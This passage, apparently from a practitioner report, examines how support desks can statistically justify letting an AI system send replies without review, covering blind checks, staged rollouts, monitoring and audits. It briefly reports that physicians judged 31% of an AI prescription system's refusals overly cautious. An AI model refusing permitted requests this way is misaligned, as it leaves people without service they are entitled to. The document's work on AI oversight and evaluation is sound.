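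Testing many categories requires stricter evidence for each. If a desk tests 20 categories that are all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20, so each category must pass at the 0.25% level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a zero-event formula that works at any such level. At 0.25%, the upper bound on the error rate is about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so with a 1% limit each category needs about 600 checks with no errors. At three minutes a check, all 20 categories would take 600 hours.

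Cho and Sun use Holm's method, which gives the same protection with somewhat less evidence. In the method's simplest form, the desk tests the category with the strongest evidence at 5% ÷ 20, the next at 5% ÷ 19, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The desk can also save work by testing only categories that have a realistic chance of passing, provided it chooses them without looking at the blind checks.

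All these figures assume that the checked cases are independent. Support tickets often are not, because one courier failure can produce fifty nearly identical tickets, and the system will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong. If 300 checks consist of 60 groups of five related tickets, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide about as much information as 100 independent checks, which raises the bound from 1% to 3%.

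*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ignoring repeated cases can matter. The researchers studied AI models that judge whether other AI agents have completed a task, using data in which agents attempted the same tasks many times. On one dataset, 98% of the judgements qualified for automation under a standard calculation that ignored the repetition. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the resamples, although the calculation was supposed to keep that figure to 5% or less. A support desk can avoid most of this problem by checking only one ticket from each incident.

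### Why checking until a category passes is misleading

Checking a category every week and automating it the first time it passes makes it more likely to pass by luck than checking it once. Suppose a category's true error rate is exactly 1%, and each week the desk checks 300 new drafts and passes the category if none has an error. The category has a 5% chance of passing in any one week, but a 45% chance of passing at least once in twelve weeks.

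Adding each week's checks to a running total reduces this effect but does not remove it. Suppose the desk plans 299 checks, finds an error, and extends the sample to 473 because the table allows one error at that size. If it finds another, it extends the sample to 628, where the table allows two. Each test is valid on its own, but a category whose true error rate is at the limit has about a 9% chance of passing at least one of them, instead of 5%.

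The simplest solution is to fix the number of checks and the number of errors allowed in advance, then decide once. The desk can still fail a category early if the results are bad, because doing so cannot lead it to approve a bad category.

A *sequential test* lets the desk review the results after every check. One version compares how probable the results would be at an error rate of 0.25% and at 1%, and passes the category when they are at least 20 times as probable at the lower rate. Each sound draft multiplies the ratio of these two probabilities by 0.9975 ÷ 0.99, and each error divides it by four. The desk can track the ratio with a score that starts at zero, adding 1 for every sound draft and subtracting 184 for every error. The category passes when the score reaches 397. If the true error rate is 1% or more, the chance of ever passing is at most 5%, however often the desk reviews the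 results.

With this freedom, a flawless category needs 397 checks instead of 299, and one with a true error rate of 0.25% needs about 740 on average. The desk should also set a maximum number of checks, and a category that hasn't passed by then stays in draft mode.

### Five categories and five decisions

For example, suppose a desk with a 1% error limit planned to test five categories. The highest plausible error rates below include a Bonferroni correction for five tests, so each is a 99% bound.

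| Category | Sent unchanged | Errors in blind checks | Highest plausible error rate | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 96% | 0 in 600 | 0.8% | Automate: the bound is below the limit |
| Refund status | 94% | 4 in 300 | 3.8% | Keep reviewing: the rate may be well above the limit |
| Complaints | 52% | Not yet checked | Unknown | Keep reviewing: correct the tone, then check |
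| Account closure | 98% | 0 in 150 | 3.0% | Keep reviewing permanently: the action is irreversible |
| Rare legal request | 18 of 20 | 0 in 20 | 21% | Leave to staff: there are too few cases to judge |

Acceptance rates for order status and refund status differ by just two points, yet the desk automates only order status. A category with a true error rate of exactly 1% would produce four or more errors in 300 checks about a third of the time, so the refund result does not prove that the category is bad. The desk should read the four errors before running more checks. If all four concern refunds to expired cards, the desk can send those cases to staff or repair the fault, then test the category again on new drafts.

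In complaints, most edits soften the tone, so the 52% is weak evidence of factual errors. But tone can be material too. A cold reply to a bereaved customer does harm, and an over-generous apology may admit liability. The desk should first decide which tone changes count as errors, then adjust the system's instructions and begin blind checks.

Account closure stays under review, although it has the best acceptance rate in the table and no known errors. Even 1,500 clean checks would not rule out an error rate of 0.3%, and the desk could not restore accounts deleted by mistake. Only a reversible version, such as a scheduled closure that the customer can cancel, could qualify to run without review, and only if the law allows it.

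If the 20 legal requests arrived over eight weeks, collecting 300 would take more than two years, and the desk would probably have replaced the model by then. Borovkov and colleagues faced the same problem at T-Tech and kept small groups of cases in draft mode until they had enough data. Merging the legal requests with the order-status requests would produce a sample of 620 with no errors, but only 20 of them would be legal requests.

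### The acceptance thresholds in practitioner guides

Guides for product teams often give a single acceptance rate instead of an error limit. *The Autonomy Dial* recommends letting a system act with a person's confirmation once people accept more than 90% of its suggestions unchanged, and without confirmation once they confirm more than 95% of its actions unchanged. Yocco's *Designing For Agentic AI* sets a target of users accepting more than 85% of plans without edits, and advises disabling automation for any task in which users undo more than 5% of the actions.

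Neither guide supports its numbers with data. Yocco calls the targets "representative benchmarks based on industry standards" and tells readers to adjust them for risk, but cites no study that compares acceptance rates with error rates. *The Autonomy Dial* calls for a "statistically significant sample" but doesn't specify its size or the hypothesis it should test.

No study could justify one acceptance threshold for every desk, because error rates can differ widely at the same acceptance rate, as they did at desks A and B. A system with 95% acceptance might make no errors, or it might make errors in 15% of drafts if every edit is a correction and reviewers catch one error in three. A 95% threshold would also reject complaint replies that staff merely reword.

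The rest of the advice in *The Autonomy Dial* is better than its thresholds. The guide tells teams to consider how serious the remaining 5% of cases are, and to keep the confirmation step if it prevents severe harm. It leaves account closures at the lowest level of autonomy and recommends planted test cases to check whether people are still paying attention. A desk can reasonably use 90% acceptance to choose which categories to blind-check first, since a category with many edits is less likely to pass, but it should use the blind-check results to decide which categories the AI may handle alone.

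### A promotion rule that can reject a good system

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a more formal rule. They divide a system's work into skills and measure how often people correct each skill in successive windows of *N* outputs. After an initial observation stage, a skill moves up a level only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
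- The correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling.
- Enough outputs pass an automatic quality score, if the organisation has a validated one.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

Because the rule requires improvement, it can promote a skill that needs more corrections than one it holds back. With a ceiling of 5%, a skill whose correction rates over four windows are 9%, 7%, 5% and 4% qualifies for promotion, but a skill that stays at 1% throughout does not. A skill with no corrections can never qualify, because its rate cannot fall.

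In practice, many stable skills will pass because of random variation. If a skill has a constant correction rate of 1% and each window contains 100 outputs, the latest window will have fewer corrections than the one three windows earlier about a third of the time. When the skill passes therefore depends on chance rather than its quality.

A low or falling correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this risk and recommend periodic seeded checks of reviewers, but their promotion formula includes no minimum catch rate. A better rule would drop the requirement for improvement, require that the correction rate is not rising, and add a minimum catch rate and a limit on errors found in blind checks.

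Their pilot did not test the promotion rule, since it promoted no skill and reported no correction rates over successive windows. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and an AI model scored the answers before any person saw them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received material on the professional's methods, which is some evidence that the material helped. The proposal's most useful features for a support desk are that a person must approve each promotion and that the system withdraws autonomy automatically when quality falls.

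### Automating only the most confident cases

A category that fails as a whole may still contain many cases that the system handles well. In *selective automation*, the system gives each draft a confidence score, sends the drafts that score above a threshold and leaves the rest to staff. Raising the threshold reduces *coverage*, the share of cases the system completes without a person. It usually also reduces the error rate among the automated cases, if wrong drafts tend to score lower than right ones.

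The score may come from the system itself or from a second model that checks its work. A high score does not establish that a draft is right. Cho and Sun tested this on questions about companies' financial reports. One AI model answered each question, a stronger model scored the answer from 0 to 1, and the first model could revise its answer up to nine times. They compared several rules, with an error limit of 5%, on 1,000 questions they had set aside.

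| Rule for releasing an answer | Coverage | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.9% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.72% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |
| One perfect score within ten attempts | 25.0% | 1.20% |

Nobody could have picked the last rule from the scores alone. Cho and Sun's method found it by having experts check a sample of the answers each candidate rule would have released, then choosing the approved rule with the highest coverage. With 1,000 expert checks, the method approved this rule in 3 of 30 trials and automated nothing in the other 27, so average coverage was 2.5%. With 5,000 checks, it approved the rule in 29 of 30 trials, and average coverage rose to 24.17%. The extra checks provided enough evidence to use a rule that had been safe from the start.

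The method needed so many checks partly because it divided them among three score thresholds, and only the answers a rule would release count as evidence for it. Every additional threshold also gives a bad rule another chance to pass by luck. Gan and colleagues tested 40 thresholds and divided their 5% allowance by 40 to compensate. A support desk with a few hundred checks should therefore choose two or three thresholds in advance.

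The desk's definition of an error matters as much as the threshold. At T-Tech, a trained scoring model decides which actions to automate, and Borovkov and colleagues set its threshold so that operators would accept a target share of the automated actions, such as 90%. This limits how often operators disagree with the system, so any error that operators routinely miss counts as a success. Blind checks of the drafts above the threshold would measure the errors directly.

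### What conformal risk control guarantees

*Conformal risk control* is a method for choosing such a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with *n* past cases for which the right answers are known, and define a loss for each case at each threshold. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the method chooses the least strict threshold at which

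(number of errors + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is an error. The expected loss on that next case is then at most α, whatever model produced the drafts.

The guarantee needs two main assumptions. The first is that the past cases and the next one are *exchangeable*, which means roughly that they come from the same mix of work and their order does not matter. A new product or a change in the refund policy can break this assumption. The second is that the loss on each case never increases as the threshold becomes stricter.

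One loss that meets the second assumption is "the system automated this case and got it wrong", because a stricter threshold can only remove cases from automation. With 1,000 checked cases and a limit of 1%, the desk could use the lowest threshold at which the system automated no more than nine wrong drafts. But this limits errors as a share of *all* cases. If the threshold automates only 300 of the 1,000, the guarantee still holds even though nine errors are 3% of the replies customers receive from the system.

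Most organisations want to limit the error rate among automated cases, but that rate can rise as the rule becomes stricter. If a higher threshold removes 100 correct drafts and no wrong ones, four errors in 400 become four in 300. Cho and Sun saw a similar rise on their harder questions: 4 of 270 answers were wrong when they allowed up to ten attempts, compared with 2 of 32 when they released only first attempts with a perfect score. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can miss its limit by almost any amount when the loss can rise as the rule becomes stricter.

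*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) offers a correction for this situation. The method estimates how much the chosen threshold would shift if one case were added or removed, and tightens the limit accordingly. In an image classification test with 1,000 cases and a 90% accuracy target, the correction was only 0.006, but it raised accuracy from just below 90% to slightly above it.

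Worst-case guarantees are much weaker. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds the excess error by an amount that shrinks in proportion to √(log *m* ÷ *n*), where *m* is the number of thresholds and *n* is the number of cases. For 20 thresholds and 1,000 cases, that expression is about 0.05 before any constants, so the bound is of little use to a desk with an error limit of 1%.

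The guarantee is also only an average over both the new case and the past cases used to choose the threshold, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If half of all desks had an error rate of 0.5% and half had 1.5%, the average would meet a 1% limit, but a desk that chooses its threshold once could be one of those at 1.5%.

Cho and Sun's method addresses this by limiting the chance of choosing a rule that exceeds the error limit, to 10% in their experiments. Angelopoulos compares conformal risk control with Learn-then-Test, an older procedure of the same kind, and finds that Learn-then-Test is more conservative and automates less. A desk that plans to keep one threshold for months should accept less automation, because its customers will be affected by that particular threshold, not by the average of many.

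## Switching a category on in steps

When a category passes its blind checks, a careful organisation switches it on for a small share of cases and extends it as results come in. The AI system has not yet sent customers replies in that category on its own, and the checks test only the wording of drafts. They can't show whether the software sends some replies twice, or whether customers who get an instant answer write back with unexpected questions.

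### From logging to automation at T-Tech

Borovkov and colleagues describe how T-Tech moved a bank's support chat towards automation in four stages: logging, draft mode, calibration and automation.

During logging, no AI system made suggestions. For at least one business cycle, typically a week, software recorded what each operator saw on the screen, the recent chat messages and what the operator did next. The developers then trained a small language model to predict the next action. On stored cases, its prediction matched the operator's action, including the details, 65.48% of the time. That figure understates the model's quality, because two operators may solve the same problem in different ways and each stored case contains only one solution.

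In T-Tech's version of draft mode, the system needed an operator's approval only for *critical* actions, those that affect the customer, such as sending a message or ending the chat. It could carry out harmless steps, such as opening a screen, without approval. An operator who rejected a critical action took over until the next critical action, and the developers used the correction as training data. This saves a lot of clicking but leaves no verdicts on the steps that skip approval, so an organisation that copies the method has to be sure those steps are harmless.

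During calibration, a second model scores each proposed critical action, and the software carries out those that score above a threshold. A person still confirms the final action, which is usually closing the chat, and can first fix earlier mistakes or finish missing work. This check is less effective for mistakes the customer has already seen. If the system gave the wrong transfer fee ten minutes earlier, for example, the operator can only apologise and correct it.

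In the automation stage, the system can complete a session without that confirmation, though T-Tech can keep requiring it for closing chats until the system closes them reliably enough. The researchers report that a new procedure reaches selective automation within about two weeks.

### Where the acceptance rates pointed

Borovkov and colleagues report acceptance rates of 91.7% for transfers, 86.73% for clicks, 84.81% for chat closures and 50.81% for free-text messages. They conclude from these rates that the procedural steps were already reliable and that messages were the main obstacle to further automation. They also report that the largest gains came from frequent, low-risk procedural work.

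For another support desk, the pattern suggests automating choices from a fixed list before automating writing. But the acceptance rates don't rank those choices by risk, which also depends on what happens after a mistake. If the system transfers a chat to the wrong team, the next person will notice, but if it closes a chat before anyone has solved the problem, nobody looks at the case again unless the customer complains. This difference matters more than the seven-point gap in acceptance rates between transfers and closures.

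Operators can also accept a high share of single steps but a low share of whole sessions. Suppose a session needs two clicks and a closure, and operators judge each step independently. At T-Tech's rates, they would accept all three steps 64% of the time, or 32% if the session also needed one message. The true figures are probably higher because real steps are not independent, as an easy case tends to be easy throughout. A desk should measure how often whole cases pass rather than infer it from the rates for each action.

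### A model trained on operators' verdicts

The scoring model starts from the same base model as the one that proposes actions. The developers trained it on the record from draft mode to read a case and a proposed action, then answer "accept" or "reject". The action's score is the probability the scoring model assigns to "accept".

Its precision on test data was 74.68%, compared with 70.84% when the researchers used the first model's own confidence as the score. Precision normally means the share of approved actions that deserved approval, which here means an operator had accepted them. The improvement is modest, and both figures are well below the 90% that Borovkov and colleagues give as an example of a business target. T-Tech reaches such a target by raising the threshold, which leaves more actions to operators.

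The two precision figures may not be comparable with that target. The researchers also report F1, which combines precision and recall (the share of deserving actions that the model approved). For the first model's confidence, the F1 formula gives 72.1%, but the researchers report 70.96%. This kind of mismatch can arise when researchers calculate each measure separately for accepted and rejected actions, then average the two results. If they did so, the 74.68% precision figure is not the share of model-approved actions that operators accepted.

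A larger problem is that the scoring model learns what operators accept, even when they are wrong. When operators reject sound suggestions as a matter of taste, as they did in over a third of T-Tech's rejections, the model learns to hold back good work. If a few hurried operators keep accepting replies that answer only one of a customer's two questions, such replies will score highly, and the system will start sending them unreviewed to customers across the category.

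A target of 0.9 is also fairly loose, because it allows one in ten automated critical actions to be ones an operator would have rejected. If about half of those rejections reflect real failures, roughly 5% of the automated actions are faulty, before counting errors that operators overlooked. That is too many for the desk with a 1% error limit. The desk could improve the scoring model by adding blind-checked cases to the training data, especially those where the checker found an error the reviewer had missed.

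### What the three randomised trials measured

T-Tech tested the system on live traffic in three trials, randomly assigning customers to groups. The same pool of operators handled difficult cases from both groups. The researchers compared the groups' traffic, escalation rates and operator time before each trial and found no material differences.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Days | Average operator time per customer | Fall |
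|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, then the system with automation | 15,500 | 7 | 227.37 to 139.15 seconds | 39% |
| Scripted chatbot, then the system with automation | 77,000 | 32 | 124.67 to 104.72 seconds | 16% |
| System with a final confirmation, then without it | 17,000 | 7 | 187.66 to 150.13 seconds | 20% |

The paper reports a 25% fall for the third trial, which does not match its averages. The difference of 37.53 seconds is 20% of 187.66 but 25% of 150.13, so the researchers probably divided by the wrong group's average. Their confidence interval, 23% to 28%, excludes 20% and seems to contain the same mistake.

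That third trial is the most useful for an organisation about to remove its last approval step, because only that step differed between the two groups. Removing the confirmation saved about 38 seconds per customer. During calibration, T-Tech tracked how often operators rejected the final action, but the paper does not report the rate, so readers cannot compare the time saved with the mistakes the confirmation had been stopping.

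In automation mode, the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Some of these sessions ended because the customer didn't reply to the system within a time limit. Any later message starts a new session. The 45% can therefore include sessions with customers who gave up, or who came back the next day because the advice didn't work.

The automated sessions were probably also shorter than average. They count as zero operator time, so if they had been of average length, automating 45% of sessions should have cut operator time by at least 45%. In the first trial it fell by 39%, even though the system also helped with the remaining sessions. An organisation that budgets for staff savings should therefore use the measured reduction in operator time, not the share of sessions automated.

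The researchers found no statistically significant change in support quality in any of the trials. Trained evaluators scored 400 random chats a day from each slice of traffic on the form T-Tech already used for its human staff. The paper calls the scoring blind but does not make clear whether the evaluators were unaware of the AI's involvement or only of each other's scores.

At 400 chats a day, the average score is accurate to about three points out of 100. A seven-day trial that sampled 400 chats a day in each group could detect a difference of about 1.6 points. That is good precision for an average, but a harmful rise in errors could still go undetected. If a serious mistake lowers a chat's score by 50 points, three more such mistakes in every 100 chats would lower the average by only 1.5 points. A desk that has set a limit on material errors should count those errors directly.

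It is also unclear whether the system sent messages without human approval. In the main text, the system carries out high-scoring critical actions by itself in the automation stage, and critical actions include sending messages. In the ethics statement, sending messages requires "explicit human approval". Both could be true if the 45% consisted of sessions that needed no message, or if the ethics statement describes an earlier stage. The trials are good evidence that automating parts of a support process can save time, but weaker evidence that a system can safely write to customers without review.

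### A small random share first

Software engineers have long released changes gradually. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a *canary* as a partial, time-limited release that engineers compare with the unchanged part of the system, called the control. In its example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail.

Suppose the desk's order-status category produces 600 replies a week and the system sends 5% of them, or 30. If an unforeseen fault spoils a fifth of the system's replies, about six customers a week receive a bad answer, compared with 120 if it sent every reply. At that error rate, at least one of the 30 replies will almost certainly be wrong. But if the error rate is 3%, there is a 40% chance that all 30 are correct. The desk can't reliably detect such infrequent errors at this step, so it needs a larger share to look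 for them.

| Step | Share automated | Automated replies | Return to review if |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 5% | 30 | Two contain a material error |
| Next two weeks | 25% | 300 | Seven contain a material error |
| Afterwards | 100% | 600 a week | The category breaches its monitoring limits |

During the first three weeks, someone checks every automated reply on the day it is sent. If the true error rate is 1%, each of the two error limits would halt the release by chance only 3% to 4% of the time. If the rate is 5%, the first limit would halt it a little under half the time and the second almost always. A single error of the most serious kind, such as showing a customer someone else's order, should stop the release immediately.

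The desk should choose customers at random, not individual tickets. Google points out that a canary's response can change a user's next request, which may then go to the control. On a support desk, a customer who gets a confusing automated answer may open a second ticket. If staff handle that ticket, the extra work counts against the staff group. T-Tech avoided this by keeping each customer in one group.

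### A comparison group

Google advises against skipping the control group and comparing this week's automated replies with last week's human ones, because time is one of the largest sources of change in any measurement. If the desk switches on automated replies about order status in the week that a courier goes on strike, customers will reopen more tickets whoever answers them. With a random control group, the strike affects both the automated and the human replies.

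After two weeks at 25%, the desk has 300 automated tickets and 900 that staff handled. If customers normally reopen 10% of tickets, chance alone would not usually produce a gap of about four percentage points between the groups. The desk must keep separate figures for each group, because when the system handles only 5% of tickets, even a serious fault barely changes the overall figure. It should also switch on one category at a time. Google strongly recommends running only one canary at once, partly because overlapping releases can contaminate each other's results.

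Comparison with a control group can still miss a problem when both groups share a resource, such as staff. If automated replies prompt many more phone calls, staff have less time for everyone, and the gap between the groups stays small even as service gets worse for both. Google therefore also recommends absolute limits, such as a maximum waiting time, that apply whatever the comparison shows.

### Who authorises each step

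Someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough, and the record should name that person. *AURA* (2026) describes AI agents that diagnose faults in recommender systems and suggest code changes. The agents have read-only access to the company's data and write code in a separate copy of the codebase, and a named person "owns every change that ships". Engineers can dismiss a suggestion as easily as they can approve it.

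Utah uses a similar rule for a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the office's director amend the company's plan only in writing, and lets either side end the pilot at any time. A support desk needs less paperwork. One signed page can state the category, the system version, the evidence, the share of customers and the stopping conditions. The person who signs should not have a bonus that depends on how much the desk automates.

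### Conditions written beforehand

Utah has also published conditions for a second pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and must agree with the system more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 closely after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine. The pilot moves to monthly random samples only after meeting both thresholds.

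Doctronic's early results show why such a condition must also specify how to count a disagreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. When they did not agree, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Both figures fall short of Legion's 98% condition, but the system would meet a 95% condition if the second physician's approvals counted as agreement.

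Requiring high agreement may also be unreasonable. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other, so two physicians might not meet a 98% agreement requirement either. A limit on material errors confirmed by a second person avoids this problem.

Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic must have a doctor review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors approving every renewal. When the system declined to renew a prescription, physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious, and a co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The earlier reviews would not have covered these new kinds of approvals, so Doctronic may have to restart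 its count of reviewed renewals.

### A tested way back

A desk can stop a bad release quickly only if it has practised doing so. Before the first customer receives an automated reply, somebody should turn the category off using test accounts and confirm that the next ticket reaches a person. The test should include a half-finished conversation, because the software may send new tickets to staff but leave open ones with the system. Engineers should also be able to restore the previous prompt. The AURA team stores its prompts as numbered versions, so it can return to an earlier one without releasing the software again.

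Switching a category off also requires staff who can take over the replies. At three minutes each, 600 order-status replies a week take 30 hours. If the manager has moved those staff to other work by the time a fault appears, switching the system off will stop the wrong answers but leave customers waiting in a long queue. The desk should keep enough trained staff available until the category has run at full volume for some time. It also needs a list of everyone who received an automated reply, so that it can correct any wrong information they were given.

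### A rollout that keeps some human review

*How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes a more cautious approach at Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prisons, probation and parole. One of its tools transcribes and summarises meetings between officers and the people they supervise, who could lose their liberty if a summary wrongly records drug use.

At first, only one or two officers use the tool, for at most 20 meetings a week, and Recidiviz's evaluators read every output within two business days. In the next phase, the cap rises to 50 meetings a week. The evaluators still read everything, and an AI grader assesses the same outputs. At 200 meetings a week, people read 10% of the outputs, including all that the system flagged. After general release, there is no cap. The AI grader assesses every output, and people read the flagged ones and a sample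 of the rest. Inagaki says automation will never take over all of the review.

Like T-Tech, Recidiviz uses a second model to judge the first. T-Tech's scoring model learned from operators who were trying to finish a case, whereas Recidiviz's grader learns from evaluators whose only job is to compare outputs with written criteria. The evaluators' labels cost more but come closer to measuring correctness. They separate errors that could lead to a wrong official decision from those that only cause hassle, and the permitted rate of each falls from phase to phase.

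The weakest point is the phase with 10% review, when people read the outputs from 20 of 200 meetings a week. If 12 of those 20 are flagged, only eight checks remain for the 188 unflagged outputs, and at that rate 300 such checks would take about nine months. The flagged cases are also not representative of the rest, so Recidiviz would have to calculate separate error rates for the two groups. Inagaki does not publish the error rates or the thresholds, and the early users are selected testers, who may be more careful than the average officer.

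A support desk can still adopt the weekly cap. If a courier strike triples the number of order-status questions, a 5% share grows from 30 automated replies a week to 90, just when the help articles are most likely to be out of date. With a cap of 30, staff answer the extra questions.

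## Monitoring an automated category and switching it off

Once a desk automates order-status replies, reviewers no longer read them before they go out, so the desk can no longer measure the unchanged-acceptance rate for that category. If the system later starts quoting wrong delivery dates, the desk won't see the errors in reviewers' edits. It needs other evidence that the category still meets its error limit, and a rule for bringing review back if it doesn't.

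### Why the remaining edits mislead

Many desks automate only the cases where the system's confidence is high, so reviewers still edit some drafts, but these are not typical of the category. Suppose a category has 1,000 cases a week. Reviewers send 98% of drafts unchanged in the 800 simple cases and 60% in the 200 difficult ones.

| Period | Drafts reviewers see | Sent unchanged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
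| Before automation | 1,000 | 904 | 90.4% |
| After the desk automates the simple cases | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The rate falls by 30 points although the drafts are as good as before, and a manager who watches only this figure might switch off a system that works well. Leaving a faulty system on does more harm. If a courier redesigns its tracking page and a tenth of the simple replies become wrong, 80 customers a week get a bad answer while the rate stays at 60%.

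Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated this problem with hospital records. They trained three models to predict the results of common blood tests, so that software could advise doctors not to order a test with a nearly certain result. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital never learns the results that were easiest to predict, and can score the models only on the rest. The models' apparent AUC fell by up to 20%, although the models had not changed.

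Their remedy is to withhold the advice in a small random share of cases and give those cases extra weight. A desk can do the same by sending 5% of the simple cases, or 40 a week, to reviewers as drafts and counting each as 20 cases. If reviewers send 39 of the 40 unchanged, the desk counts 780, adds the 120 from the difficult cases, and gets 90%, close to the true 90.4%. One more edited draft would lower the estimate by two points, so the desk should combine results from several weeks. Corbin and colleagues also found that the estimate becomes less precise as the withheld share shrinks.

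Software has to choose these cases at random. Statisticians call the difficulty of drawing conclusions when only selected cases have labels the *selective labels* problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is worse when the person who decides which cases get a label can see information that the algorithm lacks. A supervisor who takes over chats from customers who sound upset creates this problem, because the desk doesn't know how likely each chat was to be picked and so can't weight it correctly.

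### Signals from customers and staff

Several other signals continue after review stops, but each has a blind spot.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact | Replies that did not solve the problem | Customers who gave up |
| Complaint | Errors that annoy or cost the customer | Errors the customer cannot recognise |
| Reversal, such as staff cancelling a refund | Wrong actions | Wrong actions that nobody looks at again |
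| Intervention, when staff take over a case | Faults visible while the case is open | Cases nobody is watching |

A customer who reads that the refund deadline has passed may believe it and never write again. Asking customers directly does not solve this, because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy, according to a practitioner quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. The level of complaints is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate, but a sudden change in that level deserves attention.

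The system's replies can also delay the evidence that they were wrong. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a version of this in medicine, where an AI recommendation may change the outcome that doctors would use to judge it. On a support desk, the system might tell a customer whose parcel is lost to wait ten days. If the desk counts only repeat contacts within a week, it will record that reply as a success. The counting period should be longer than the longest wait the system recommends.

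Some failures also raise the share of cases that the system hands to staff. If a new product brings in unfamiliar questions, the system's confidence may drop, and more cases will then fall below the threshold. The share won't rise when the system is confidently wrong, such as when it quotes an outdated help article.

### Interrupting instead of approving

People who watch a system work can come to oversee it mainly by intervening. In a 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Code users, summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each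 action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The study did not measure whether either group caught the agent's errors. People gave missing context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In at least 36%, they interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much, or because they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. The interruption rate therefore does not measure how often the agent made errors. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early, so the comparison does not prove that individuals changed their habits.

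This kind of oversight suits work that people have time to stop and can easily undo. A coding task can run for many minutes, and a developer can usually restore the old code. A support system can send a customer the wrong refund deadline in a second, and staff can only correct it afterwards. Interruption could help in a long chat with several steps if somebody is watching, but a support desk that sends single replies needs audits.

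### How many cases to audit

An audit sample is a random selection of automated cases that people check afterwards, using the same method as in the earlier blind checks. At 10,000 cases a month, a 5% audit covers 500 cases. Checkers should find about 5 errors if the true error rate is 1%, and about 15 if it has risen to 3%.

The next table sets an alarm for each sample size and shows how well it separates those two rates.

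| Cases audited | Expected errors at 1% | Expected errors at 3% | Alarm at | Chance of alarm at 1% | Chance of alarm at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 errors | 9% | 44% |
| 200 | 2 | 6 | 5 errors | 5% | 72% |
| 500 | 5 | 15 | 10 errors | 3% | 93% |

With 50 cases, the alarm misses a tripled error rate more often than it detects it. Finding no errors in 50 cases provides almost no reassurance, because it would happen 22% of the time even at a 3% error rate. With 500 cases, the desk would detect the rise in the first month about 90% of the time. Smaller increases take longer to detect. If the rate only doubles to 2%, an alarm set at ten errors sounds in a little over half of months.

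The number of audited cases matters far more than the percentage audited. A category with 600 replies a week has about 2,600 a month, so a 5% audit covers only 130. To audit 500 replies, the desk would have to check 19% of them for a month or 5% for nearly four months. At three minutes each, 500 audits take 25 hours.

A month is too long to wait if the system suddenly breaks. The auditors can check 25 of the month's 500 cases each working day and add a second alarm that goes off if they find at least three errors in one day. If a fault caused errors in a fifth of replies, this alarm would go off on the first day about 90% of the time. If the true error rate stayed at 1%, it would go off by chance about once in two years.

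Auditors, like reviewers, can miss errors because errors are rare. At a 1% error rate, they see 99 sound replies for every bad one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which data labellers received feedback on cases with known answers. The experiment varied the share of positive cases, and labellers were less likely to miss rare cases when the mix was balanced. Adding known errors to the auditors' pile can serve the same purpose, as long as the desk leaves them out of the error count.

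*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system at Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. An AI model screens customer-service conversations around the clock and ranks them by suspicion. Complaints, long chats and requests for a human can make a conversation more suspicious, but none of them is enough to confirm a fault. The system then inspects the most suspicious conversations, those near the borderline, and some with low scores or of rare types. Inspecting only suspicious conversations finds more errors per hour, but the last group is included to reveal kinds of failure that the model has not learned to flag.

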